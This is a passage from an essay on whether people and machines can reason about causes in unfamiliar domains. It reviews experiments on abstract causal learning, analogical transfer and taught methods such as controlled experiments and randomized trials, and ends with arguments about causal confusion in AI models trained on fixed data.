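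Another mistake is to ignore an independence that the graph implies. For example, barometer readings and storms are independent once we know the air pressure. This follows from the Markov assumption that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its direct or indirect effects can give us more information about it. Adults often violate this assumption. In an example from Sobel and Legare, people learn that smoking thickens the blood vessels and raises the risk of cataracts. They judge that a heavy smoker with thick blood vessels is more likely to get cataracts than a heavy smoker with normal ones, although the graph implies that the risk is the same for both.

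As in the earlier case of Lisa, the smoker, people may be adding a variable from their knowledge of the body. If so, they are reasoning correctly, but about a different graph from the one they were given. Sobel and Legare suggest that this could explain why children respect the Markov assumption with blicket machines while adults, who have more knowledge to add, violate it in problems about health.

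If that explanation is right, these violations are bad evidence for premise 3, which predicts that people will reason worse where they know less. The explanation can't easily account for every error, though, and people may also just be poor at this kind of calculation. Park and colleagues point out that people violate the Markov assumption even in graphs with only three variables, yet their estimates of causal strength in graphs of the same size are "remarkably rational". So how well people reason about causes seems to depend partly on the kind of causal question, as well as on the domain.

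### What the experimenter supplies

A defender of premise 3 can say that none of these settings was really unfamiliar, because the experimenter had already chosen the variables. The students who judged the rays didn't have to think of rays as a possible cause or decide to count mutations. Sobel and Legare similarly point out that theories that calculate the strength of a cause assume someone has already identified the candidates. Outside the laboratory, one could measure countless things, most of them irrelevant.

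The experimenter also hinted that there was something to find. People can tell from a story about testing medicines for side effects which things could be causes and which could be effects. Participants in the headache experiment were even told in the instructions that patients had been randomly assigned to the two groups, which rules out most confounders. Many of the adults in these studies were psychology students, who may have learned about confounders in class.

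Finally, people knew something about the objects. Even a four-year-old knows that a machine can respond to what someone puts on it. *The Blicket Within* (Sobel, Yoachim and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments in which four-year-olds recognized that blocks with different parts inside could have different effects on the machine. So the children brought some idea of how objects work to a machine they had never seen before.

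All of this is true, but making this reply means giving up the strong claim, because none of this knowledge amounts to a detailed model. If people can find out which causes work and how strongly with so little knowledge, they need at most a sketch, which is the moderate claim. Some of the knowledge in the sketch, such as the knowledge that actions can have effects, is also too general to belong to any one domain.

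The point about variables is harder to answer. Somebody has to think of measuring air pressure before they can use general assumptions to learn what it does. Park and colleagues argue that most current methods in artificial intelligence work on variables that somebody else has already defined, but that human causal learning didn't evolve to work that way. They think causal invariance helps people notice when they have the wrong variables. Suppose someone believes that fibre keeps blood sugar down, but finds that whole fruit does this and juice with the same amount of fibre doesn't. Fibre apparently works in one setting and not in the other, so "amount of fibre" is probably the wrong variable. The right one may be whether the fibre still forms intact cell walls, which slow the release of sugar.

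People can tell that something is wrong with the variable without knowing anything about food. But Park and colleagues say that what people replace it with depends on the domain, and on their knowledge and imagination. Someone who had never heard of cell walls could see that their theory of fibre had failed and still not know what to measure next.

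## Learning abstract causal knowledge and reusing it

People who don't know what to measure in a new domain may still know what sort of causal relation to look for. Premise 4 says that assumptions learned in one domain do not serve in another. It looks weakest for abstract causal knowledge, which is knowledge of a form of causal relation that many specific models share. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, give the example of a microwave oven, which runs only if it has power and somebody presses the button. Most people know that appliances in general work like this, so when a new digital speaker stays silent, they check both the power cord and the play button. Psychologists also call such knowledge an overhypothesis, because it is a hypothesis about which kinds of hypotheses are likely to be true.

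### From three machines to a fourth

Hierarchical Bayesian models describe one way people could learn abstract causal knowledge. The lower level contains models of particular systems, such as which blocks set off a particular machine. The higher level contains beliefs about the form such models take, such as whether the machine needs one block of the right kind or two. Each problem the learner works on changes her beliefs at both levels. What she learned about particular blocks does not help with new blocks, but she can start the next problem with her updated beliefs about the form.

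Suppose a learner meets a new kind of blicket machine. She starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a single blicket is enough to set it off (the one-object rule) rather than two blickets together (the two-object rule). She then tries three such machines, each with its own blocks, and the results from each are three times as probable under the two-object rule. Her odds for the one-object rule fall to 3 to 1 after the first machine, to even after the second, and to 1 to 3 after the third. Together, the results are 27 times as probable under the two-object rule.

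A fourth machine comes with new blocks D, E and F. Neither D nor E sets it off alone, but D and F together do. If each block has an even chance of being a blicket, the eight possible combinations of blickets and non-blickets are equally probable. Under the one-object rule, only one combination fits, in which F is the only blicket. Under the two-object rule, two combinations fit, because D and F must both be blickets but E may or may not be. The new data are therefore twice as probable under the two-object rule, and her odds in its favour rise to 6 to 1. Someone who had not seen the first three machines would go from odds of 9 to 1 against the two-object rule to 9 to 2 against it.

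| | Probability that D is a blicket | Probability that E is a blicket | Probability that F is a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the first three machines | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Has seen the first three machines | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1 |

Both learners saw the same things happen to D, E and F, but they disagree about D because of what other blocks did on earlier machines. Neither contingency nor causal power can explain this disagreement, because both measures compare only what the fourth machine did with and without D.

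### Testing students with new blocks

In *Learning the form of causal relationships using hierarchical bayesian models* (2010), Christopher Lucas and Thomas Griffiths tested whether people learn this way. Lucas describes the experiments in detail in *Acquired Abstract knowledge in causal induction* (2010).

In the first experiment, 57 students watched an experimenter put blocks on a machine. For one group, the machine worked only when blocks A and C were on it together. For a second group, A was enough. For a third group, A could set off the machine but once failed to. The experimenter told the students which of these blocks were blickets. Everyone then saw the same events with new blocks. D alone failed to set off the machine three times, E alone failed once, and D and F together worked twice.

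Students who had seen the two-object machine thought D was more likely than not to be a blicket, while those who had seen the reliable one-object machine thought this much less likely. The students also wrote down how they thought the machine worked. Of the answers that made sense, 12 of 13 in the first group fitted the two-object rule, compared with 3 of 16 in the second.

Lucas and Griffiths built a model that allowed for many rules besides these two. If n is the number of blickets on the machine, then:

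P(machine works) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

Here b is the number of blickets at which the machine works half the time, and g is how sharply its behaviour changes around that number. If b is 1.5 and g is 20, the machine almost never works with one blicket and almost always works with two. If b is 0.5, one blicket is enough. A learner starts by treating some values of b and g as more probable than others, and revises these probabilities with each machine. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings, compared with 0.83 for the best possible predictions that ignored the training.

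In another experiment, 102 students had to work out which training blocks were blickets. The training still affected what they thought of D, but the differences were smaller. People also learned how reliable the machine was. In a further experiment, 41 students saw block A set off the machine in either five of six attempts or one of six. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely D was to be a blicket after it had, as before, failed three times alone. The average was 1.8 after the reliable machine and 3.8 after the unreliable one, which makes sense because three failures mean little if the machine usually fails anyway.

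### Children and adults

Lucas, Griffiths and two colleagues then compared adults with children, mostly four- and five-year-olds. In the first experiment, after seeing a two-object machine, children said D was a blicket about 66% of the time and adults only about 24%. But the children might just have been more willing to call things blickets, or might have picked whichever blocks were on the machine when it lit up.

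Lucas and colleagues therefore ran a second version with 74 children and 82 adults. They added an event in which D, E and F together set off the machine, so that it had now worked half the times D was on it and half the times E was. These are the percentages who called each block a blicket:

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| D, after a two-object machine | 92% | 25% |
| D, after a one-object machine | 32% | 11% |
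| E, after a two-object machine | 68% | 11% |
| E, after a one-object machine | 28% | 11% |
| F, after a two-object machine | 88% | 71% |
| F, after a one-object machine | 80% | 82% |

The experimenter also asked which blocks they would use to turn the machine on. After the two-object machine, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. None of the children chose more than one after the one-object machine. So the children and adults disagreed about how the machine worked, and not just about the meaning of "blicket". (Researchers have since given language models versions of this task.)

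Adults' reluctance wasn't specific to machines. In a third experiment, 27 adults saw the two-object pattern with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze. None identified D as the kind of flower that causes sneezing, although the pattern implied that it was.

Children may start out less certain about what form causal relations take. When the researchers fitted the model to the adults' answers, the average starting value of b was 0.2 with a variance of 0.05, which amounts to near certainty that one blicket is enough. For the children it was 1.2 with a variance of 1.9, which leaves room for many rules. However, the experiments can't rule out that children start with the same beliefs as adults and explore unlikely explanations more freely.

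This result is hard to reconcile with premise 3, because the adults knew far more about machines and flowers than the children and did worse. It also bears on premise 4. Lucas and colleagues think adults prefer the one-object rule because most causal systems they have met worked that way. If so, the adults applied an assumption from familiar systems to an invented machine and invented flowers, and it misled them. They may not have learned all of this assumption from experience, though, because children who had seen no training machine also leaned towards the one-object rule, and only 42% of them called D a blicket.

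### Choosing tests with a rule in mind

In these experiments, the experimenter chose what people saw. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to choose their own tests, and the best test depends on the rule. Trying the blocks one at a time will find every blicket if one is enough to activate the machine, but will find none if the machine needs two.

In *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, Jiang and Lucas (2024) had 212 people run their own tests on simulated machines. Everyone practised with three blocks, and some practised again with six, before a final machine with nine. They had 45 seconds for each machine. People who had practised on two-object machines put more blocks on the final machine in their first test, before they had any evidence of how it worked. When the final machine followed the one-object rule, people whose practice had matched it tended to identify the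 blickets more accurately, and the difference was significant among those who had made at least nine tests. When it followed the two-object rule, matching practice made no significant difference, but it did help in a second experiment with six blocks, so nine may have been too many.

In that experiment, 250 people practised on a machine that needed one, two or three blickets. With that many, the machine worked either every time or 75% of the time. They then had 20 tests to find the blickets on a machine that needed two. Jiang and Lucas compared several models of how people choose tests. In the main model, people carry what they have learned about the rule to the next machine and choose tests to learn more about both the rule and the blocks. A rival model was the same except that people start afresh with each machine.

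The evidence for transfer was mixed. Six blocks allow 64 tests, so choosing at random gives each one a probability of 0.016. On average, the model without transfer gave the tests people chose a probability of 0.059, slightly more than the 0.055 from the model with transfer. But the model with transfer best described the largest group of participants, and the model without transfer best described the second largest. Together these groups made up 73.6% of participants. Jiang and Lucas suggest that the model without transfer did well on average because its starting assumptions are less definite, so it gives a moderate probability to many different strategies.

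One participant who had just practised on a two-object machine still began by testing single blocks. Participants like this one may have treated the practice machine as a special case. Most of the participants whom the transfer model described best seemed to care more about learning the rule than about finding the blickets, even though finding them was the task. Knowing the rule would help more with later machines.

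### Applying a causal law to new objects

People can carry over knowledge of what a cause does, as well as how many causes an effect needs. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2021), in *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?*, showed people a "magic" stone that moved up to an ordinary stone and changed the ordinary stone's colour or shape. If a red square turns a blue circle red, perhaps magic stones pass on their colour, or perhaps square ones turn things red. A single observation fits many such laws, yet people's predictions for new pairs of stones followed clear patterns. They preferred simple laws that covered groups of similar objects, and they defined these groups more by the features of the magic stone than by those of the stone it changed.

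The order of the questions also affected participants' answers. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a model in which people apply a law they have already used whenever it fits, and think of a new one only when it doesn't. This takes much less effort than comparing every new pair with everything seen so far, but it makes later answers depend on earlier ones.

### Building a complicated rule from a simpler one

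Order matters even more when people have to combine ideas. The same three researchers studied this in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023), which reports four experiments with 570 people. An egg with stripes and spots touches a stick made of segments and changes its length. The rule is:

new length = stripes × old length − spots

An egg with two stripes and one spot therefore turns a stick of three segments into one of five. Some people first saw three examples in which only the stripes varied, so they could learn that stripes multiply the length. They then saw three harder examples that also had spots. Others saw the hard examples first. By the end, both groups had all six examples on the screen, and they predicted what would happen to new sticks.

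| | Easier examples first | Harder examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for new sticks | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| People who stated the rule correctly | 37.8% | 6% |

Guessing would give 5.9% correct predictions. Of those who worked out the multiplication from the easier examples, 79% then found the whole rule. Among people who began with the harder examples, 89% first came up with a complicated idea, such as one rule when there are more stripes than spots and another when there are fewer. After seeing the easier examples, half of these people kept their complicated idea or made it even more complicated.

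Zhao and colleagues propose that people store an idea that has worked and then treat it as a single building block. This would explain why people can find a combination in two attempts when it is too complicated to find in one. Another version of the experiment supports this. Its later examples also fit subtracting the spots before multiplying, which would give our egg a stick of four segments. About a quarter of people reported the original rule, and only one person reported the alternative.

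But when other people saw those later examples first, few found either rule. If reuse alone explained the results, these people should have stored the subtraction, then multiplied its result and reached the alternative rule, but only five reached it. People also seem to generally prefer to combine effects by adding or subtracting them at the end.

If what people can learn depends on what they have already worked out, they may fail to learn causes in an unfamiliar domain either because they cannot reason about it at all or because they saw the examples in an unhelpful order.

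### Escape rooms and learning algorithms

Abstract knowledge can also include the pattern of arrows in a causal graph. *Human Causal Transfer* (2018) introduced OpenLock, a task in which people try to escape a virtual room by moving levers in the right order. In a common-cause lock, one lever frees two others, either of which then opens the door. In a common-effect lock, either of two levers frees a third, which opens the door. Some people started with locks that had four working levers, while others first practised on six locks that had three working levers.

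People transferred the structure of the smaller locks to a larger one, most clearly with common-cause locks, which were also easier. The researchers gave the same task to a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. It didn't learn the locks' shared structure.

*Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019) then tested a wider range of reinforcement learning algorithms, which also transferred poorly. The paper's own program did better and showed patterns of transfer similar to people's. As in the machine example, it learned at two levels, with particular levers at the lower level and the structure of locks at the higher one.

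The program had an advantage, though, because Edmonds and colleagues built in the assumptions that the situations share an abstract structure and that particular features of the environment behave the same way in each. The other algorithms had to discover that there was anything to carry over. So the comparison shows how much such assumptions help, but it doesn't show that a learner must have them from the start. Neither assumption is about locks, however, so a designer could give them to a program for a different domain. The other algorithms were also those available in 2018 and 2019, so their failure is weak evidence about current systems.

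### Learning what causes are

If people can learn that a kind of machine needs two blickets, they may also be able to learn far more general causal knowledge. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning to Learn Causal Models*, use a hierarchical Bayesian model to explain how learning about several causal systems can speed up learning about later ones. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, go much further and ask whether a learner could acquire the idea of causality itself, including the principle that an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes.

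Goodman and his colleagues ran computer simulations in which a learner received data about events in many separate systems. The learner had to work out a causal model of each system and, at the same time, the general laws that all the models obeyed. It often learned the general laws before it had worked out the individual systems. The researchers call this the blessing of abstraction.

A learner can become confident of a general law before working out how any particular system behaves. Suppose the data from each system favour a certain law by only 2 to 1, and favour one answer about which variable in that system affects which by the same ratio. A learner who starts with even odds and sees ten systems ends up favouring the law by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, because all ten bear on it, while the odds on which variable affects which within each system are still only 2 to 1.

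This suggests where general causal assumptions could come from if people aren't born with them. But the simulated learner started with a logical language that could express the correct theory and its rivals, and a way of comparing them by Bayes' rule. The systems it learned from were already divided into variables and all obeyed the same laws. It also learned more easily when it had simple built-in ways of detecting relevant events, such as its own actions. So a general-purpose causal reasoner may not need to start with an idea of causality, but if it doesn't, it needs a powerful way of learning one. The simulations don't show that children acquire the idea this way.

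### Causal understanding in other animals

Goddu and Gopnik (2024) argue in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* that two things distinguish human causal understanding from that of other animals. One is generality, meaning that people can represent a causal relation without tying it to a particular setting. The other is that people can represent it without tying it to anyone's actions.

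Many animals learn about causes through their own actions, as a dog does when it learns that barking gets it let out. But even clever animals such as chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows have trouble learning from events they didn't bring about. A person who sees the wind shake fruit from a tree can conclude that shaking the branches would work too. People also use the same idea of cause to think about a key opening a lock and about the moon, which nobody can move, causing the tides.

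Animals that use tools can seem to understand why the tools work, but this apparent understanding often fails to carry over to new circumstances. In one experiment, chimpanzees watched someone wave two sticks, one stiff and one floppy, and could then use either to reach for a reward. They didn't reliably choose the stiff one, and often tried many times with the floppy one.

Other evidence suggests that some animals do understand causes. Apes looked for hidden yogurt at the end of a trail of yogurt drips only if the drips had appeared after someone hid the yogurt, not before. Rats seem to learn some causal structure by watching and then use it to act. Goddu and Gopnik accept these findings but consider the evidence for fully human-like understanding in other animals very limited.

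Human babies start out with narrow causal knowledge too. If an experimenter ties a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, the baby soon learns to kick to make the mobile move. But if the experimenter moves the ribbon to the other foot, the baby has to learn again. So people seem to develop general causal knowledge.

If Goddu and Gopnik are right, people use the same idea of a cause in every domain, so premise 4 is false of that idea. But people might still have to learn most of what causes what separately in each domain.

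### Transfer within one kind of task

In their last experiment, Lucas and Griffiths tested whether people would apply a causal rule in a different domain. Sixty students read about a two-object rule and then judged new cases that could fit either that rule or another. Some stories were about blickets that set off a machine, and others were about rodents called daxes that frightened a cat. Students applied the two-object rule much less when the story changed between training and test than when it stayed the same.

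The experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether any transfer between the stories remained. Lucas takes the drop as evidence that people had learned something about a particular kind of system, and were not just readier to see two-object rules everywhere. That seems sensible, since a machine needing two blocks is little reason to think that a cat will fear only pairs of rodents.

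Premise 4 is therefore roughly right about this kind of knowledge, but people who fail to transfer it may still be able to transfer abstract knowledge. They may have correctly judged that it didn't apply. A better test would use two very different domains that share a causal form, and measure whether learning the form in one improves people's performance in the other.

In most of these experiments, people went from one set of blocks to another, from small locks to larger ones, or from a few eggs and sticks to a few more, usually within minutes. The tasks looked alike and often used the same words, so people had good reason to expect that what they had just learned would be useful again.

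## Analogies, taught methods and far transfer

Premise 4 says that assumptions learned in one domain do not work in another. If this is right, it should be easiest to confirm with problems that look nothing alike, since people have little reason to expect that what they learned on one will help with the other. A well-known series of experiments used such a pair, a story about a fortress and a problem about a tumour.

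### The fortress and the tumour

In the tumour problem, devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way, and weaker rays would affect neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) found that only 8% of 50 students thought of this solution without help.

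Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that a large force would set off the mines while small groups can pass. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they reach the fortress together. An army and rays have little in common, but both plans work because weak forces combine at the target. Of the students who read this story and were told that it might help, 76% proposed converging rays.

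In a later experiment, students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant stories, supposedly for a study of memory. Twelve were then told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them (92%) solved the tumour problem. Of the 15 who weren't told this, only 3 (20%) solved it, and 2 of those 3 said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The hint didn't specify which story to use or how, so most students evidently had the knowledge they needed and could apply it, but didn't notice that it was relevant without the hint.

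Some students failed to notice the analogy even when they had already started working on the tumour problem. Twenty students worked on it for ten minutes, read and recalled the fortress story, and then returned to the problem. Seven then solved it without a hint, and another six solved it only after a hint.

These groups were small, but later results were similar. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% with a story and a hint.

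They also suggest why noticing is so hard. We remember a past situation when it shares enough features with the current problem, so tumours and rays make people think of hospitals, not generals. It would be better to search memory using only the features that affect whether a solution will work, such as a central target that one can approach from several sides. But people who don't yet understand a new problem can't reliably tell which features those are.

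If this is right, people should notice the connection more often when the problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students had to work out how to use a laser to mend the filament in a sealed light bulb, when a beam strong enough to do it would break the glass. Without any hint, 81% suggested aiming several weak lasers from different directions. Only one of ten students with other textbooks did. So people can use a solution from a classroom in a laboratory days later, at least when the problems are as similar as one about rays and one about lasers.

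### Comparing two stories

Gick and Holyoak reported in 1983 that people do better on the tumour problem after reading two stories with the same solution. In the additional story, a fire chief has people surround a fire and throw their buckets of water all at once. Participants wrote down how the stories were alike, and those who described the shared solution well were more likely to solve the problem. *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful replication, from 2023, which confirmed that two stories help more when the principle is stated in words.

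Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the benefit lasts. The table shows how many people found the converging rays:

| What people did before the tumour problem | Solved it before a hint | Solved it before or after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Read two stories and compared them | 47% | 68% |
| Read two stories without comparing them | 16% | 74% |
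| Compared two stories, then spent 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories a week earlier | 7% | 47% |

After half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, people who had compared two stories did no better on the tumour problem without a hint than people who had read nothing. Yet 71% solved it once they had a hint, so they hadn't forgotten the stories. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to use the stories without a hint a week later and in a different setting. This took three stories, detailed questions that drew attention to the solution, and a slightly reworded tumour problem that made the likeness clearer.

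These experiments support part of premise 4. People often fail to use what they know when a new problem comes from another domain. But according to the premise, such knowledge does not help there, and most participants used it successfully after a hint. The experiments also gave participants only one or a few stories and did not teach them a method. People might more easily recall something they learned as a method, with a name and a purpose. The entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people are especially likely to retain the structure two cases share if it has a label.

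### Changing one thing at a time

Schools teach a general method of this kind, the control-of-variables strategy. To find out whether something makes a difference, one changes it and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a child wants to know whether a ball rolls further off a steeper ramp. If she compares a golf ball on a steep, smooth ramp with a rubber ball on a shallow, rough one, she can't tell whether the slope, the surface or the ball made the difference.

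In *All Other Things Being Equal*, Chen and Klahr (1999) had 87 children aged seven to ten design experiments with springs, ramps or objects sinking in water. They taught the strategy to about a third of the children by showing them good and bad comparisons and explaining what made each good or bad, and also asked them questions about their own experiments. Another third got only the questions, and the rest got neither.

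Before the teaching, 34% of the first group's experiments were valid tests. Afterwards, the children used the same equipment to test other variables as well, and 65% of their experiments were valid. About a week later they used two other sets of equipment, and 61% and 64% of their experiments were valid. The other two groups didn't improve significantly. The youngest children learned the strategy but didn't carry it to new equipment. There, 35% of their experiments were valid, compared with 29% for untaught children of the same age who had answered the questions.

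Seven months later, the children at one of the two schools took a written test in class. It described experiments on plant growth, baking cookies, model airplanes, drink sales and running speed, and asked whether each was a good test of a particular variable. Nobody mentioned the earlier lessons. By then, all the children there who had taken part in the study had learned the strategy. Among the older children, about ten and a half years old, 79% of those who had learned it got at least 13 of the 15 answers right, compared with 15% of their classmates who hadn't taken part. Among those a year younger, the figures were 40% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance.

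This is far transfer in both time and subject, and it counts against premise 4, but it is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Only 24 of the 55 children had learned the strategy, and they had volunteered through their parents, so they may already have been more interested in science than their classmates. Asking whether something is a good test also gives children a clue about what sort of idea they need, which the tumour problem doesn't. The children were therefore more like the students who got a hint.

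Many later studies confirm that students can learn the strategy. Schwichow (2016) combined 72 studies with 5,355 students aged 6 to 24. On average, students who were taught the strategy scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than those who weren't, which would put the average taught student ahead of about 73% of the untaught ones. Results varied widely, and a few studies found a negative effect. Teaching worked better when it included demonstrations of good experiments (0.69, compared with 0.48 without them). It also worked better when teachers helped students see that their own experiments couldn't answer the question (0.80, compared with 0.53), but almost all of those lessons included demonstrations too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

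Chen and Klahr also asked some of the children what they believed about springs, ramps and sinking objects before and after the experiments. The children who had learned the strategy knew significantly more afterward, although their lessons hadn't covered the right answers. The other groups didn't improve significantly, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. If the result is real, these children used a general method to acquire domain knowledge, which reverses the order in premise 2.

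### Causal diagrams and prior knowledge

Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, gave people simple causal diagrams and asked them to choose what to do. The diagrams improved decisions in unfamiliar scenarios but made them worse in familiar, everyday ones. The strong claim, which requires a detailed model of the domain, seems to imply the opposite, that causal information will be most useful to people who already know the domain well.

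People had no detailed model of the unfamiliar scenarios, but they could follow a few arrows in the diagram to work out which action would have the desired effect. In the familiar scenarios, they already had beliefs about what causes what. They may have had trouble combining these beliefs with the diagram, or they may have given up a sound habit because the diagram left out the reason for it.

This result is compatible with a more careful version of the strong claim. The diagram is a model of the domain, so the experiment tested whether people can use a model, not whether they can learn one from evidence. It also measured how much the diagrams changed people's decisions. People may still choose better in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones, even if a diagram helps them only in unfamiliar ones. But the result does show that knowing more about a domain doesn't always help people reason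 with new causal information about it.

### Letting a coin decide

A child testing one factor in a ramp experiment can keep the others the same because she can list them. Nobody can do this with hospital patients, who differ in countless ways, many of them unknown. Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning the treatment at random.

Suppose we want to know whether a drug helps patients survive. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, where 1 means that the patient survives and 0 that the patient dies. We only ever see one of the two. The average effect of the drug is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the patients, which equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). If a coin decides who gets the drug, the treated patients are a random sample of all the patients, so their survival rate estimates the average of Y(1). In the same way,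 the survival rate of the untreated patients estimates the average of Y(0). In symbols, with E for the average:

E[Y | drug] − E[Y | no drug] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Without the coin this can fail, as it did in the earlier example where doctors chose who got the drug.

Nothing in the argument mentions how the drug works. Suppose that, unknown to anyone, there are two types of patient, and the drug helps one type and harms the other:

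| | Share of patients in the trial | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Type B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All patients | 100% | 54% | 68% |

A trial with 500 patients in each group would find a benefit of about 14 percentage points, typically to within about 3 points, even if the researchers did not know there were two types. A researcher who relied on changing one thing at a time would need to know about the types to keep them equal.

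The trial does assume that patients take the treatment they were assigned and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. These assumptions are general, but it can take knowledge of the domain to see when they fail. For instance, anyone who knows how infections spread will expect that vaccinated people may protect unvaccinated ones.

Somebody also has to choose what to test and what to measure. Researchers need a candidate drug before they can run a trial to see whether it works, and the trial won't reveal a side effect that nobody records. Chen and Klahr had already named the variables for the children in their study, and they suggest this may be why the children did relatively well even before any teaching.

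Knowledge of the domain matters most when people want to use the result somewhere else. Suppose only 20% of the patients at another hospital are type A. Then 58% would survive without the drug and 56% with it, so a drug that saved lives in the trial would lower survival there. A larger trial at the first hospital would not reveal this. Predicting it requires knowing that the type of patient matters and how common each type is at the new hospital. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright make this argument in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They accept that a trial can estimate an average effect with few assumptions about how a treatment works, but think that applying the estimate elsewhere requires knowing why the treatment worked. They also point out that chance can leave the two groups in any single trial unequal in ways that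 matter.

A randomized trial is therefore a general method for answering a narrow question. It can test drugs, fertilizers or teaching, and it gives the average effect on the people or fields in the trial. People can use it to discover that something works without a detailed model of how, which refutes the strong claim as a claim about what people can find out.

### Shared methods and individual minds

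One could reply that this shows little about individual minds. Most people never invent a randomized trial, and many don't change one thing at a time until somebody teaches them to. Chen and Klahr cite a study in which adults and children spent ten weeks exploring what affected various outcomes. Even after 20 sessions, fewer than 75% of the adults' conclusions were valid. For the fourth graders, who are nine or ten years old, the figure was below 25%. On this view, people are general causal reasoners mainly because they share methods and institutions, and a person without these would reason well only in a few familiar domains.

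Ronald Fisher developed the theory of randomized experiments in the 1920s and 1930s while working on crops, and by the late 1940s doctors were using randomization to test a drug for tuberculosis. Since then, researchers have been able to use the method without working out for themselves what a wheat field and a hospital ward have in common. Institutions can also check how others use it. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, found that a study comparing three ways of teaching the control-of-variables strategy met its standards without reservations. It listed the study's strength as being a well-implemented randomized controlled trial, which a reviewer can judge without being an expert on how children learn.

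Scientists may not depend much on distant analogies either. According to Chen and Klahr, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar found that researchers in leading molecular biology laboratories got most of their ideas for new experiments from analogies, but usually from close ones, such as a variant of a procedure they already knew.

But individuals contribute more than this reply suggests. Somebody has to recognize that a method can solve a new problem, and the experiments with the fortress story show that this is often the hardest part. Somebody also had to invent each method. Even the children who only answered questions about their experiments had part of the idea, since 63% of them designed a valid experiment and correctly explained it at least once. Most of them then went back to worse experiments. Teaching seems to have led children to consistently use an idea that many could already grasp.

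According to Premise 5, people are the only example of broad causal intelligence. If much of that breadth comes from shared methods, the example is a society with its schools, records and experiments, more than any one person. The fact that individuals transfer so little unprompted would then be less discouraging for work on machines, because people can write down a method and give it to a machine. The machine would still need a way to recognize where the method applies and to work out what to measure.

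## What theory says about a general-purpose causal reasoner

No machine can reason about causes without causal assumptions, so a general-purpose causal reasoner would have to build the right model for each new domain from general assumptions, earlier knowledge and whatever evidence it can get. Many AI systems get most of their evidence from a large, fixed collection of data, such as text from the internet, and it isn't obvious that learning to predict this data can teach them what causes what.

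### Shorts and ice cream

In 2022 the machine learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that a model trained only to predict fixed data is likely to end up causally confused, meaning that it is wrong about which things affect which others. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the weather is sunny. People in shorts buy ice cream with probability 0.90 if the sun is out and 0.25 if it isn't, but the data don't include the weather. The rate that a model learns then depends on the climate where the data came from:

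P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × P(sun | shorts) + 0.25 × P(no sun | shorts)

In a place where 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, the rate is 0.77, and in a place where 20% are, it is 0.38. A model that learned the rate in the first place will do badly in the second. Adding data from the second place doesn't solve the problem unless the data include which place each record came from. Without that information, a model trained on equal amounts of data from both places learns a rate of about 0.58, which is wrong for both.

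The confusion does more harm when somebody uses the model to choose actions. An ice cream seller might hand out free shorts because people in shorts buy so much ice cream. But shorts don't make people want ice cream, and may slightly reduce the desire by keeping them cool. Kirk and Krueger expected such failures because developers train models on fixed data and then let them act, which creates situations missing from that data. They also doubted that further training on new data would be enough, since the model might just replace 0.77 with 0.38 without learning why the rate had changed.

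Part of this problem would affect any learner. A person who knew neither the weather nor the place couldn't do better than the average rate. A model trained on text often has more information, because a passage that mentions shorts may also mention sunglasses or the month. Kirk and Krueger accepted that a model could guess at hidden causes, but thought it could never know which guess was right without interventions or labels for where the data came from. Their claim is too strong as a general rule, because time order and the faithfulness assumption can sometimes show which guess is right from observation.

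The AI researcher Owain Evans objected that text records more than which events go together, because people also write about interventions, their results, and causality itself. To predict such text well, a model has to learn general principles, such as that correlation isn't causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. It could then make reasonable guesses about the effects of its own actions, and training on the actual effects would improve those guesses. Evans added that he had learned most of his science from books and papers, not from controlled experiments.

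This is a good reply to Lange and Kording's claim that more data can't help with confounding. They write that finding out whether smoking causes cancer or some hidden trait causes both requires either an expert's knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. But a large collection of text contains a good deal of each.

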